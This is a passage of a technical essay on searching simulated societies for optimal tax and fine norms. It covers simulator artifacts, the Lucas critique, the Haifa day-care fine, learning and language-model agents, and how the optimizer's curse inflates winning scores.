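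If we ignore evaders for now, confiscation passes all the wealth through the fund, which grows by 5%, so total wealth multiplies by 1.05 at each step and by 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 over a run of ten steps. Under a flat tax of 28%, close to the average rate in the norms selected for equality, only 28% of the wealth earns the return, so the total multiplies by 1 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 1.014 at each step and by 1.15 over the run. A search that scored prosperity by total wealth would rank confiscation above any moderate tax.

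Confiscation also does well on equality. Set the chance of catching an evader at its maximum of 50%, call each agent's payment from the fund one share, and ignore for now that shares grow. After every step, each taxpayer owns exactly one share, having just handed over everything else. An evader who gets caught also ends the step with one share. An evader who escapes keeps what it had and adds a share to it. An evader's average holding, m, therefore settles where

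m = m/2 + 1, so m = 2

The Gini index needs the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair in both directions:

- Each of the 10 evaders owns on average one share more than each of the 190 taxpayers, which gives 2 × 10 × 190 × 1 = 3,800.
- Two evaders differ by 4/3 of a share on average, because each has its own run of luck, which gives 10 × 9 × 4/3 = 120.
- Mean wealth is (190 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 200 = 1.05 shares.

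Gini index = 3,920 / (2 × 200² × 1.05) = 0.047

equality = 1 − 2 × 0.047 = 0.91

Shares actually grow by nearly 5% a step, so an evader's older shares are worth a little less than its newest. Allowing for this lowers the Gini index to about 0.043, but the score still rounds to 0.91.

The published search may stop once a candidate scores above 0.9. It returned norms that score 0.95, but if it had generated a norm of total confiscation first, it could have stopped there and returned that norm as its optimum.

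Confiscation looks so prosperous because the fund earns 5% however much it holds, while private money earns nothing, and because collecting the tax is free. Changing either of these assumptions removes the advantage. The table shows total wealth after ten steps as a multiple of the starting total, again without evaders.

| | Flat tax of 28% | Tax of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% return, free collection (as published) | 1.15 | 1.63 |
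| No return, free collection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% return, collection costs 6% of the money collected | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The ranking reverses once collection costs more than about 4.8% of the money collected, because the fund then loses more in collection than it earns. This would not show up in the equality score, which stays at 0.90 or 0.91 in all three cases because the Gini index ignores total wealth.

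### Step order, ties and hard limits

An instruction such as "rank the agents, tax them, pay out the fund" doesn't specify whether the program ranks the agents again before paying out. Under the norms selected for fairness, an evader caught in the richest segment loses everything, because the 66% tax and the 56% fine together exceed 100%. If the program then re-ranks the agents, the evader gets a share of the poorest segment's 2% of the fund. Otherwise, the evader gets a share of the richest segment's 9%, which is 4.5 times as much because the segments are the same size. Whether the program re-ranks the agents could therefore affect the fairness score.

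Ties can have an even larger effect. Under the 100% tax, about five evaders have just been caught when the run ends, and each owns exactly as much as each of the 190 taxpayers. The poorest segment has 40 places, which the program must fill from these 195 equally poor agents. If it chooses at random, about one evader is included and the fairness score is about −0.8. If its sorting rule puts evaders below taxpayers of equal wealth, all five are included and the score is 0. If the rule puts them above, none are included and the score is −1. The norms and the final wealth of every agent are the same in all three cases. None of these scores would win a search for fairness, but if the top scores were closer, the way the program breaks ties could determine which norms win.

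Hard limits on variables can hide a norm's effect or determine how well it scores. In the tax model, nobody can pay more than they own, so under the 100% tax every fine rate from 0% to 100% has the same effect, and any fine the search returned would be arbitrary. The 50% cap on catching evaders matters much more. Without it, the authority could catch every evader at every step, all 200 agents would own the same amount, and the 100% tax would score a perfect 1 on equality. The cap is realistic, but only it keeps the 100% tax from beating the published optimum.

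### Updating everyone at once

Many simulators update all agents at once, computing each one's next move from the same snapshot of the society. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, tested whether this matters by rerunning Martin Nowak and Robert May's model of cooperation. Its players sit on a square grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player does better by defecting, although all do better if everyone cooperates. Players then copy the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. In the original model, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, which looked like evidence that living among fixed neighbours helps cooperation survive.

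Huberman and Glance started with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. Updating all players together reproduced the published pattern. When they updated one player at a time, at the same average speed, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any start with at least one defector. They argued that social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at once, so updating one player at a time is usually the better choice. Cooperation recovered when players acted on out-of-date scores, and longer delays led to more of it.

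Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, disputed the general conclusion, reporting that their essential results also hold in continuous time, on irregular layouts, and when the best scorer wins only with some probability. The two results are compatible if the updating method decides the outcome in some versions of the game and not in others. The exchange therefore shows that simultaneous updating can reverse a result and that the modeller has to check whether it does, but it doesn't show that simultaneous updating is wrong.

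Whether simulated agents should act simultaneously or one at a time depends on the norm. Simultaneous payment may represent a yearly tax deadline fairly well, because everyone faces the same date. Drivers deciding whether to park illegally act one at a time, and each sees whether the last one was penalized.

### Run length and starting conditions

Under a flat 28% tax with equal payments from the fund, the wealth gap between two taxpayers shrinks to 72% of its size each step. A gap of 60 units falls to about 22 after three steps and about 2 after ten. The score from a three-step run would therefore depend mostly on the starting distribution, while the score from a ten-step run would depend mostly on the norms. The tax model doesn't tie a step to a month or a year, so neither length is more realistic.

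Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, show how much can depend on this choice. They re-implemented two influential models that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. Axelrod studied the other kind of norm, a habit that a group enforces on itself. Each of his 20 agents can defect, which gains it 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. An agent that sees a defection may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. An agent's boldness sets how much risk of being seen it will accept, and its vengefulness is its chance of punishing a defection it sees. After every four rounds, successful agents leave more copies of themselves, with occasional random mutations.

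In the second model, agents can also punish those who saw a defection and did not punish it. Axelrod called this a metanorm. He ran the model five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm against defecting became established every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo made 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was established in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over the long term it usually collapsed. Once hardly anyone defects, the few remaining defections are unlikely to be seen, so an agent who lets one go unpunished is unlikely to be caught either. Vengefulness then drifts down, boldness rises, and the norm collapses. Galan and Izquierdo also showed mathematically that starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can carry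 the population from any state to any other.

Other changes had effects just as large:

- With a mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the norm collapsed much sooner.
- With both metanorm payoffs cut to a tenth, which Galan and Izquierdo consider more realistic, it collapsed quickly and stayed down. In the original, an agent could gain 3 points from defecting in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.
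- With a different rule for copying successful agents, the results varied a great deal. Under one rule, the long-run chance of finding the norm collapsed was close to 100%. All the rules fit the idea that successful strategies spread.
- With the reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs.

A search for the payoffs that best sustain cooperation might exploit the last result by recommending that defection be made *more* tempting. This works in the model because frequent temptation keeps defections visible, which gives agents more chances to punish bystanders who let them pass. Galan and Izquierdo point out that the argument needs a strong link between punishing defectors and punishing bystanders, which the model has because one number, vengefulness, controls both. If people could do one without the other, those who obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others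 would gain an advantage, and the norm would probably not last.

Galan and Izquierdo accept that real societies sometimes change too much for a million generations to mean anything. But they reply that nobody knows how many generations of such a model correspond to the short term in a real society, and that Axelrod asked whether metanorms prevent collapse, not whether they delay it. They don't intend their paper as a criticism of Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986. His model and the cooperation game show that a simulator's settings can reverse a social result. Neither came from a search for norms, so they don't show how often this happens in norm synthesis.

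### Testing the selected norms

Most of these checks take little computation compared with the search. They are most useful on the selected norms and those that scored nearly as well, because a simulator that works well under ordinary rules may work badly in the part of the parameter space where the search found its winner.

Galán and colleagues recommend running a model in extreme cases that the modeller fully understands, such as with very few agents or with parameters at their limits. In the tax model, that means setting every tax rate to 0% and then to 100%, and working out by hand what should happen. The confiscation example takes about ten minutes. The modeller should also check whether any winning parameter value is at or near a limit. The norms selected for equality and those selected for fairness both set the chance of catching an evader close to its cap, so the modeller should find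 out what happens when the cap moves.

A designer can test whether a result depends on technical choices by scoring the top twenty or so candidates again with a different step order, a different rule for ties, one-at-a-time updating, half the run length and ten times the run length. Changing the random number generator or the computer can matter too, because programs round their numbers. On most machines, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, which is enough to break a tie or trigger a rule about debt. The ranking matters more than the scores, since a shift that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect which one wins. If the winner drops to twelfth when the run doubles in length, the designer needs a reason from outside the simulator for preferring one length.

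Having an independent programmer rebuild the model from its published description, without looking at the original code, catches errors and reveals choices that the description leaves out. Axelrod's paper did not specify how to keep the population at exactly 20, so Galán and Izquierdo had to make up a rule. They also had to decide what happens when all agents earn the same payoff, and found that a different decision can change the long-term results significantly. Mathematical analysis can find similar faults. Galán and colleagues cite Ehrentreich's proof that the mutation rule in a simulated stock market, which should have been neutral, pushed the model's results upward.

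Montes and Sierra's Shapley values help show which mechanism produces the score. The norms selected for equality gain 0.61 over the baseline, of which the tax rates account for 0.50 and redistribution for 0.03. But "switching off" the redistribution norm in their method means dividing the fund equally, so the 0.03 measures only the effect of departing from equal shares, and paying the money back may still be essential.

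Shapley values of norms also don't measure the effects of background mechanisms such as the 5% return, which stays on in every combination. The designer has to switch off these mechanisms one at a time and score the winning norm system again. In the tax model, setting the return to zero removes the entire difference in prosperity scores between norm systems, so the search was selecting norms only for how well they put money into the fund.

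A model that passes all these tests may still be a poor guide to the society. Galán and colleagues call a model correct if it does what its developers intended and valid if it is accurate enough for its purpose, and a model can be correct without being valid. Varying the technical choices tests only the variations that somebody thought of. An independent programmer who faithfully rebuilds the tax model will reproduce its 5% return and free collection, and both programs will show total wealth growing fastest under a 100% tax. In both, 190 taxpayers will also hand over everything they own ten times in a row without working less or hiding any of it.

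## Modeling how people will respond to the norms

Taxpayers who faced total confiscation would hide their money, stop earning it or move away, but agents in the tax model can do none of these things. Behavioral misspecification is this kind of mismatch between how simulated agents respond to norms and how people would.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy poorly predict the effects of another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy and on what they expect from it. Suppose a town's inspectors check one bus in twenty and find that 3% of passengers have no ticket. A planner who treats that 3% as fixed will conclude that the town can dismiss its inspectors and lose only 3% of the fares, overlooking that more passengers may stop buying tickets once nobody checks them.

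To see what this does to a search, write F(N, b) for the expected score when the norms are N and people behave as described by b. Under the old norms N₀, people behaved as b₀, and the modeller fitted the simulator to that. Under new norms they will behave as b(N). If everything else in the simulator is accurate, the simulator error is

S(N) − R(N) = F(N, b₀) − F(N, b(N))

This is zero at N₀ and usually small nearby, but it can be large further away. Norms close to N₀ usually score about the same as N₀, so a search that finds a large improvement tends to have moved far from N₀, to norms under which nobody has observed how people behave.

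Montes and Sierra's optimal norms for the product of equality and fairness take 79% of the wealth of the second-poorest fifth of the society at every step. The three richer fifths pay between 56% and 65%. Evaders have a 31% chance of being caught, and those caught in the second-poorest fifth lose everything.

An agent in that segment who owns 100 units keeps 21 if it pays. If it evades, it has a 69% chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise keeps nothing, so it keeps 69 on average. Evading also beats paying on average in the three richer segments, where an evader loses about 31% of its wealth per step. These averages leave out the risk that a caught agent may drop into the poorest segment, which shares only 2% of the fund, so some agents would still do better by paying. But all 190 law-abiding agents pay because the program gives them no alternative.

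Adding people's response to the model helps only if that response is right at a tax rate of 79%. For example, a modeler might have tax records covering rates between 20% and 30%, with 5% of people evading at the lower rate and 6% at the higher. A straight line through these points predicts 11% evasion at 79%, or about 22 agents in 200. Another possible rule is that a small group always evades and everyone else starts to evade once the tax exceeds the average loss from evading, here 31%. This rule fits the records about as well, because the rates in them never reached 31%, but it predicts that the whole segment evades at 79%.

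### What happens to the fairness score if evasion spreads

The highest possible fairness score falls once the evaders outnumber the 40 places in the poorest segment. For E evaders, where E is more than 40,

highest possible fairness score = 2 × 40/E − 1 = 80/E − 1

| Evaders among the 200 agents | Highest possible fairness score |
|---|---|
| 10 (as published) | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −0.20 |
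| 160 | −0.50 |
| 200 | −0.60 |

The norms selected for fairness score 0.93. No norm system can reach that score once there are 42 evaders, which would happen if only one in six law-abiding agents began to evade. The norms with the 79% rate have a published fairness score of 0.88. If half of the 160 agents in the four segments where evasion pays on average began to evade, the score could not exceed 0.

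As the number of evaders grows, the formula also gives good and bad norms more similar scores. Without norms, the score stays near −0.6 however many evaders there are. The best possible norms raise it by 1.6 with ten evaders, by 0.4 with 100, and not at all when everybody evades.

Montes and Sierra point out that if evaders outnumbered the places in a segment, the formula would need modifying to keep its maximum at 1. One obvious modification, counting how many of the 40 places evaders fill, could give norms a perfect score with 100 evaders even if the other 60 finished higher up, some perhaps at the very top. The score wouldn't show that the norms had failed to deter anyone.

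They call the choice of ten evaders arbitrary and say that they left out the agents' reasoning to keep the model simple. Their general method allows agents that decide in complex ways, and they expect the optimal norms to depend on how the agents decide and on the mix of agent types. The published tax rates are therefore optimal for one society of 190 payers and ten evaders, and the search gives no reason to expect them to be optimal for another.

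### A fine that made people later

The models discussed so far omit an ordinary response, which is that people avoid what makes them worse off. A modeller who adds deterrence may still get the direction of the response wrong, as *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) showed with a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

The centres closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract specified no penalty. For four weeks in 1998, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. The other four served as controls. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking, but closer to the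 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

The weekly counts give these averages per centre:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four control centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
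| 9–16, remaining weeks of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and did not come back down. It rose in all six centres, while the control group showed no trend, so a seasonal change is unlikely to explain the increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer competing accounts of why this happened. In the first, parents are perfectly rational and selfish, and they learn about the manager from the fine. Before the fine, they didn't know how she would react to repeated lateness, and she might even have expelled the child. By responding with a 10-shekel fine, she shows that she is the mild type, so parents test her patience for a few weeks and settle at a higher level of lateness. Cancelling the fine doesn't make her look any stricter, so the lateness persists.

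The second account concerns social norms, meaning shared expectations. Parents first saw the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people buy as much of a service as they find convenient. This explains the rise well, but it explains the last four weeks less well, because the old restraint should have returned once the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further expectation, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They also mention that one more late parent adds almost no work for the teacher if others are late already, so the fine may have moved each centre from a state where few parents are late to one where many are.

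They conclude that they cannot distinguish between the first two accounts with their data. The difference matters to a modeller because the first could appear in a simulation of selfish agents, provided the agents are uncertain how strict the authority is, while the second requires agents whose motives change.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine backfires, and they accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. The offence they studied was mild and certain to be detected, unlike most tax evasion. Researchers later ran an online survey based on the day-care scenario and a parallel one about reporting income. Fines reduced rule-breaking in both, and respondents went back to their earlier behaviour when the fine ended. The survey doesn't refute the field result, because respondents weren't facing the pressures of a real late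 pickup, but it does make it unwise to build the backfiring effect into a simulator as a general law.

### When incentives crowd out moral motives

The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed behavioural experiments and argued that incentives that appeal to self-interest can fail by undermining the moral values that lead people to act for the common good. Such incentives may signal that selfishness is appropriate, teach people to become more self-interested over time, or weaken their sense that they are acting by their own choice. Bowles cites the Haifa day-care fine as an example, though he grants that other interpretations are possible. Bownds (2008) reproduces the passage in *Self interest versus 'moral sentiment' in economic policy*.

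Boston Review's *The Moral Economy*, a review of Bowles's book of the same name, identifies the assumption he attacks: that policymakers can add an incentive and leave moral sentiments as they were. A simple calculation shows what follows if the assumption fails. Let f be the fine for being late, and let m be the parent's reluctance to impose on the teacher, expressed in money. A parent comes on time unless lateness is worth more than f + m. Suppose the reluctance is worth 25 shekels when there is no fine and 5 shekels when there is one. A fine of 10 then lowers the total barrier from 25 to 15, while a fine of 30 raises it to 35. In general, the fine backfires when

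f < m before the fine − m after it

If the simulator keeps m fixed, every increase in the fine improves compliance, so a small fine will look like a safe way to gain a little in a search over policies. If m can fall, the best policy may be a large fine or none at all.

The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the day-care case. If the reluctance had stayed at 5 after the fine ended, the barrier would have dropped again, from 15 to 5, and lateness should have risen a second time, but it only went from 18.5 to 18.7. Either some reluctance came back, or the 10-shekel fine had deterred almost nobody.

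Crowding out also complicates the usual answer to the Lucas critique, which is to model people's goals and derive their behaviour from them, assuming that goals don't change when policies do. If Bowles is right, the goals can change too. In a talk summarized in UCTV's *Is it Time to Rethink the Idea of the Amoral Economic Man?*, he argued that policies designed for entirely selfish citizens can make people more selfish than they would have been under other policies.

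### Fitting behaviour to data

The most direct remedy is to measure how people respond and give the agents those responses. Good measurements exist for some norms, including speeding fines. In *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues*, Traxler and Dušek (2023) compared drivers just below and just above the speeds at which fines jump. These drivers drove almost equally fast but owed different amounts. They found that a 10% higher fine lowers the share of drivers who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points. In the tax model, by contrast, every caught evader pays in full immediately.

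This is a small effect, and it is easy to misuse. Suppose that 80% of drivers pay on time at the current fine, and that nobody else ever pays. A search for the fine that raises the most money might extend the measured effect in a straight line. If the fine rises by x times its current level, revenue relative to today's fine is

(1 + x) × (80% − 12% × x)

which is highest at x = 2.83. The search would recommend a fine nearly four times the current one, with 46% of drivers paying on time and revenue more than doubled. Nothing in a measurement of small increases supports such a prediction. Drivers might accept a much higher fine, or they might refuse en masse and fill the courts. The estimate is sound, but the search uses it where it has no support.

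Xue and colleagues note other faults in everyday data: internet users are not a random sample of the population, people may behave differently online and offline, and recommendation algorithms influence the recorded behaviour. Field experiments avoid many of these problems, but they are costly and sometimes illegal or unethical.

Even complete records can mislead if the modeller summarizes them badly. Zheng and colleagues showed this in a simulated economy where they could observe every agent. By comparing taxes paid with incomes reported, they estimated the elasticity of income, a measure of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, at about 0.87. But when they tried many values in Saez's formula for optimal taxes, a value of about 3 produced the highest welfare. Much of the gap arose because the agents trade with each other. A higher tax on the most skilled agent made it buy fewer materials,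 which lowered the incomes of the poorest agents, although the tax didn't apply to them.

In the simplest version of the formula, the revenue-maximizing top tax rate is 1 / (1 + a × elasticity), where a describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top. With a = 2, the rate is 36% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 14% at an elasticity of 3.

A behavioural model fitted to data still has two kinds of error that a search for the best norms can exploit. Its predictions can be wrong outside the range of the data, where they depend on the form of the fitted curve. They can also be wrong because the fitted quantity omits something, such as the effect of one person's response on someone else. A designer can limit the first kind of error by recording the range of each norm in the data and marking every candidate outside that range.

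### Letting the agents learn along with the policy

Agents can also learn their own responses. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning at two levels. Each agent learns to maximize its own utility under the current taxes, while a planner above them learns to set taxes that maximize social welfare given what the agents do. The agents move around a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps, and the planner can change the rates at the start of each year.

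An agent's utility is

(C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it owns, L is its total labour, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. No rule states how agents respond to a tax. They work less under high taxes if that raises their utility.

Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each new tax schedule changes what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the cost of labour first and taxes later, and initially exposed the agents to highly random taxes. The agents had practised under a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimize in earnest. This bears directly on the Lucas critique, because the agents are already familiar with unusual tax schedules.

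In a simple economy where the planner and the agents each decide once, the method produced nearly the same taxes as Saez's formula, as it should. In the larger economy with four agents, its taxes scored 8% higher than the Saez taxes on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The agents also learned to game the taxes. The planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on either side, so high earners concentrated their income in some years and earned little in others. To see how this can reduce their tax, suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120, and 10% on anything above 160. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. If it earns 40 in one year and 280 in the other, it pays 4 and 88, or 92 in total, on the same income.

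A progressive schedule removes the advantage. With rates of 10%, 30% and 60% on the same brackets, the steady earner pays 80 over the two years and the gamer pays 116. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a simplified version of the progressive United States schedule. A model with fixed behaviour would not have shown gaming under any schedule, so the search could have chosen one whose revenue depended on nobody discovering how to game it.

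Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt to the policy. This is true of the simulated agents, but whether it is true of predictions about people depends on whether the agents want what people want and can do what people can do. The model covers only rational behaviour, and its agents' goals involve only coins and labour. It leaves out any sense of obligation to pay or embarrassment at being fined. Zheng and colleagues say that the results are not ready for use in real policy. They also ran trials with human participants.

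Their agents can shift income between years but can't conceal it or emigrate with it. A search will therefore tend to overrate taxes that are easy to escape in ways the designer left out. It may also favor norms that score well only because the agents haven't finished learning. If a loophole takes a million practice rounds to discover and the agents have had half a million, the tax schedule containing it looks better than it is. To test for this, the designer can freeze the winning norms, let the agents keep learning for much longer, preferably from several different starting points, and see whether the score falls.

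Using learning agents could lead to the opposite error, overestimating tax evasion. Selfish agents in the tax model would quickly discover evasion under the 79% rate, and the search would reject those norms or select heavier enforcement. Where many people pay out of a sense of duty, that enforcement would be excessive. On Bowles's argument, it might also weaken their sense of duty, and the resulting evasion would appear to confirm the model.

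### Language models as stand-ins for people

The third remedy replaces hand-written or learned agents with language models, each prompted to act as a particular person. This is attractive for norm design because a language model can respond to a norm's wording. An agent in the AI Economist would treat a 10-coin "fine" and a 10-coin "late-pickup charge" identically, whereas a language model prompted to act as a parent in Haifa could treat them differently. Its training data also includes many accounts of guilt, spite and civic duty, motives that economists struggle to put into a utility formula.

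The case for these agents depends on whether they predict how people respond when the norms change, which is hard to establish. A model that reproduces the day-care result may have been trained on descriptions of it, since the experiment is among the best known in its field. A fair test uses a policy change whose outcome was unpublished when the developers trained the model, and records the prediction in advance.

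The test should also compare predicted changes with real ones, because a model can predict levels accurately and still be useless for choosing norms. Suppose that a new fine lowers compliance in a town from 90% to 80%. Simulation A predicts a rise from 91% to 92%, and simulation B predicts a fall from 70% to 60%. A is closer to the true level both before and after the fine, but anyone relying on it would favor the fine. B is 20 points too low both times but correctly predicts the 10-point fall. Comparing simulated answers with those from an ordinary opinion survey tests only the levels.

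A language model's fluent answers may also misrepresent behaviour, because a model trained on text might learn what people say they would do rather than what they do. Much of what people write about fines resembles the online survey, in which respondents expected fines to deter, more than the day-care centres, where fines did not. The text also comes from societies under existing rules, and few people have described living under a 79% wealth tax levied ten times in a row, so the Lucas critique applies again.

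Two hundred agents that run on the same language model also share its errors. If the model makes everyone ten points too honest, adding agents or runs will not average the mistake away. And if the search can change the wording of a norm as well as its numbers, it may find phrases that make the agents unusually obedient but don't have that effect on people. This could not happen in the tax model or the AI Economist, which have no wording to exploit. One check is to reword the winning norm in several ways without changing its meaning and run the simulation on each version, ideally with language models from different developers. If compliance varies a lot between wordings, the designer should not trust the score.

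Language models can also help build a conventional simulator, for example by setting its behavioural rules. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of work on 20 complete policy problems with expert solutions. The best system scored 24.5% on a measure of how much its text overlapped with the experts'. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, so current ones may do much better. Overlap with an expert's wording is weak evidence of a simulator's quality, and no evidence that the simulated people behave like real ones.

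A designer with limited time can combine the remedies, since they have different weaknesses. Data can determine how agents behave under norms close to the existing ones, learning agents can search for ways around the winning norms, and language models can suggest reactions that nobody thought to include, such as treating a fine as a price. If their predictions differ on whether a norm raises or lowers compliance, averaging them would be a mistake, because the response to that norm is what the designer most needs to measure in people.

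## Running enough simulations to tell the best norms from the luckiest

Even a simulator that predicted people's responses perfectly would score the same norm system slightly differently on each run, because chance decides who starts out rich and which evaders get caught. Averaging over many runs reduces this sampling error, but a search that returns the highest of thousands of averages still tends to pick norms whose runs happened to go well. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, an error called selection bias or the optimizer's curse.

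### Why the highest score is too high

Take a fixed list of candidates, such as one generation of a genetic algorithm. Each estimated score Ŝ(N) is right on average, so its expected value is S(N), the score over an endless number of runs. Let A be the candidate with the highest expected score and W the one with the highest estimated score. Because W won,

Ŝ(W) ≥ Ŝ(A)

This holds however the runs turn out, so it also holds on average:

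E( Ŝ(W) ) ≥ E( Ŝ(A) ) = S(A)

The expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. W's expected score is at most S(A), so on average the estimate overstates W's score as well. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a similar proof and adds that the bias disappears only if the best candidate is certain to win.

The bias in the winner's score is largest when all the candidates are equally good, since the winner then leads only by luck. Its size depends on the number of candidates and on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an average over runs and the expected score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three equal candidates, 1.5 with ten, 2.5 with 100, and 3.9 with 10,000. The bias therefore grows slowly as more candidates are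 tested.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They also simulated a choice between three options of unequal value, but a programming error made the bias look smaller than it was. A reader noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures:

| Gap between one option and the next, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overstatement, in standard errors |
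|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Their original figure for a gap of one standard error was 0.22, less than half the correct value.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the same subject, stresses that choosing the top-scoring norm may be sound even though its score is biased, and that the mistake is to believe the score. If every candidate gets the same number of runs and the noise is similar for all of them, choosing the highest score is still sensible, but the authority should expect the norm to do a little worse than its score.

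### How much luck the tax scores contain

The published details of the tax model are enough to roughly estimate its selection bias. Montes and Sierra's papers do not include the arithmetic that follows.

If each of the ten evaders independently has a 96.5% chance of finishing in the poorest segment, which gives the published fairness score of 0.93, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of

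2 × √(0.965 × 0.035 / 10) = 0.12

and the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.12 / √500, or about 0.005. The search could make at most 50,000 evaluations, from 100 candidates in each of 500 generations. If all 50,000 were equally good, the luckiest would be about 4.2 standard errors too high, which is only 0.02.

The true figure is probably smaller, because most candidates score too far below the best to win by luck. It could be larger if the evaders are not independent. But even if all ten were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 0.016, and luck cannot inflate a score of 0.93 by more than 0.07.

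The papers don't give enough detail to calculate the noise in the average equality score, but it has an upper limit. A score that stays between −1 and +1 and averages 0.95 over 500 runs cannot have a standard error above 0.014.

Noise therefore adds little error to the published scores. Changing the assumption that 190 agents always pay can shift the fairness score by far more than 0.02.

With only ten runs per candidate, the standard error for fairness would be 0.037. The luckiest of 50,000 candidates would gain about 0.16 if scores had no ceiling, but a candidate with an expected score of 0.93 can gain only 0.07 before it reaches the maximum of 1. Many candidates would reach that maximum. Ten runs contain 100 evaders, and a candidate with an expected score of 0.93 puts all of them in the poorest segment about one time in 35, compared with about one time in 2,400 for a candidate with an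 expected score of 0.85. A long search could easily give both a perfect score, which would make it impossible to tell from their scores which was better.

Researchers are likely to mistake lucky norms for good ones in simulators built from language-model agents, because each run is slow and expensive. Noise also matters when a norm's score depends on rare events. Suppose that under some norm system one run in 1,000 ends in the collapse of the common fund. There is a 61% chance that 500 runs will include no collapse, so a search that grades norms by their worst run would often rate this system as perfectly safe.

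Noise can change which norms win even when it barely changes the winning score. Two tax schedules whose scores differ by 0.005 may treat the second-poorest fifth of the society very differently, and luck could decide between them. Under the norms selected for equality, the second-poorest fifth pays 29% and the middle fifth pays 26%. It isn't clear whether equality requires the poorer group to pay the higher rate or whether the reverse would have scored just as well. Repeating the whole search several times with different random numbers would help answer this. If the searches reach similar scores with different tax rates, the authority has some freedom to choose the rates on other grounds.

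### Discounting a score for its noise

A designer who knows how noisy the scores are can correct them with a method called shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the average of all the candidates. If both the noise and the expected scores follow a bell curve, the formula is

E[true score | observed] = m + t² / (t² + s²) × (observed − m)

A candidate's true score is its expected score in the simulator, and its observed score is its average over the runs made. The candidates' true scores have mean m and standard deviation t, and the observed score has standard error s. The fraction t² / (t² + s²) is close to 1 when the true scores vary much more than the noise, so the score hardly changes. It is close to 0 when the differences between observed scores are mostly noise.

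Suppose a town is comparing schedules of parking fines whose true scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Schedule P has an observed score of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.05. The fraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, so the corrected score is

0.50 + 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.74

Schedule Q has a higher observed score, 0.84, but it had a quarter as many runs, so its standard error is 0.10. Its fraction is 0.5 and its corrected score is 0.67. The town should prefer P. If both schedules had the same standard error, shrinkage would lower their scores without changing their order.

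*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by corrected scores removes the bias and leads to better choices on average, provided that the assumed distribution of true scores is right. In practice the designer has to estimate that distribution. One way is to subtract the variance due to noise from the variance of the observed scores. If the fine schedules' observed scores have a variance of 0.0125 and s² is 0.0025, then t² is 0.01.

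It is difficult to decide which candidates to include when estimating t. A genetic algorithm starts with random norms, whose scores vary widely, and ends with close variants of the best ones, whose scores may be nearly equal. If t comes from the first generation, the formula will make almost no correction, even when the order of the last few contenders is due to luck. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that methods of this kind are sensitive to the assumed distribution, perhaps especially after selection. They work on online experiments at Meta and propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce the problem. The bell-curve assumption also fails close to a score's ceiling, so the formula would be unreliable for a fairness score of 1.00 from ten runs.

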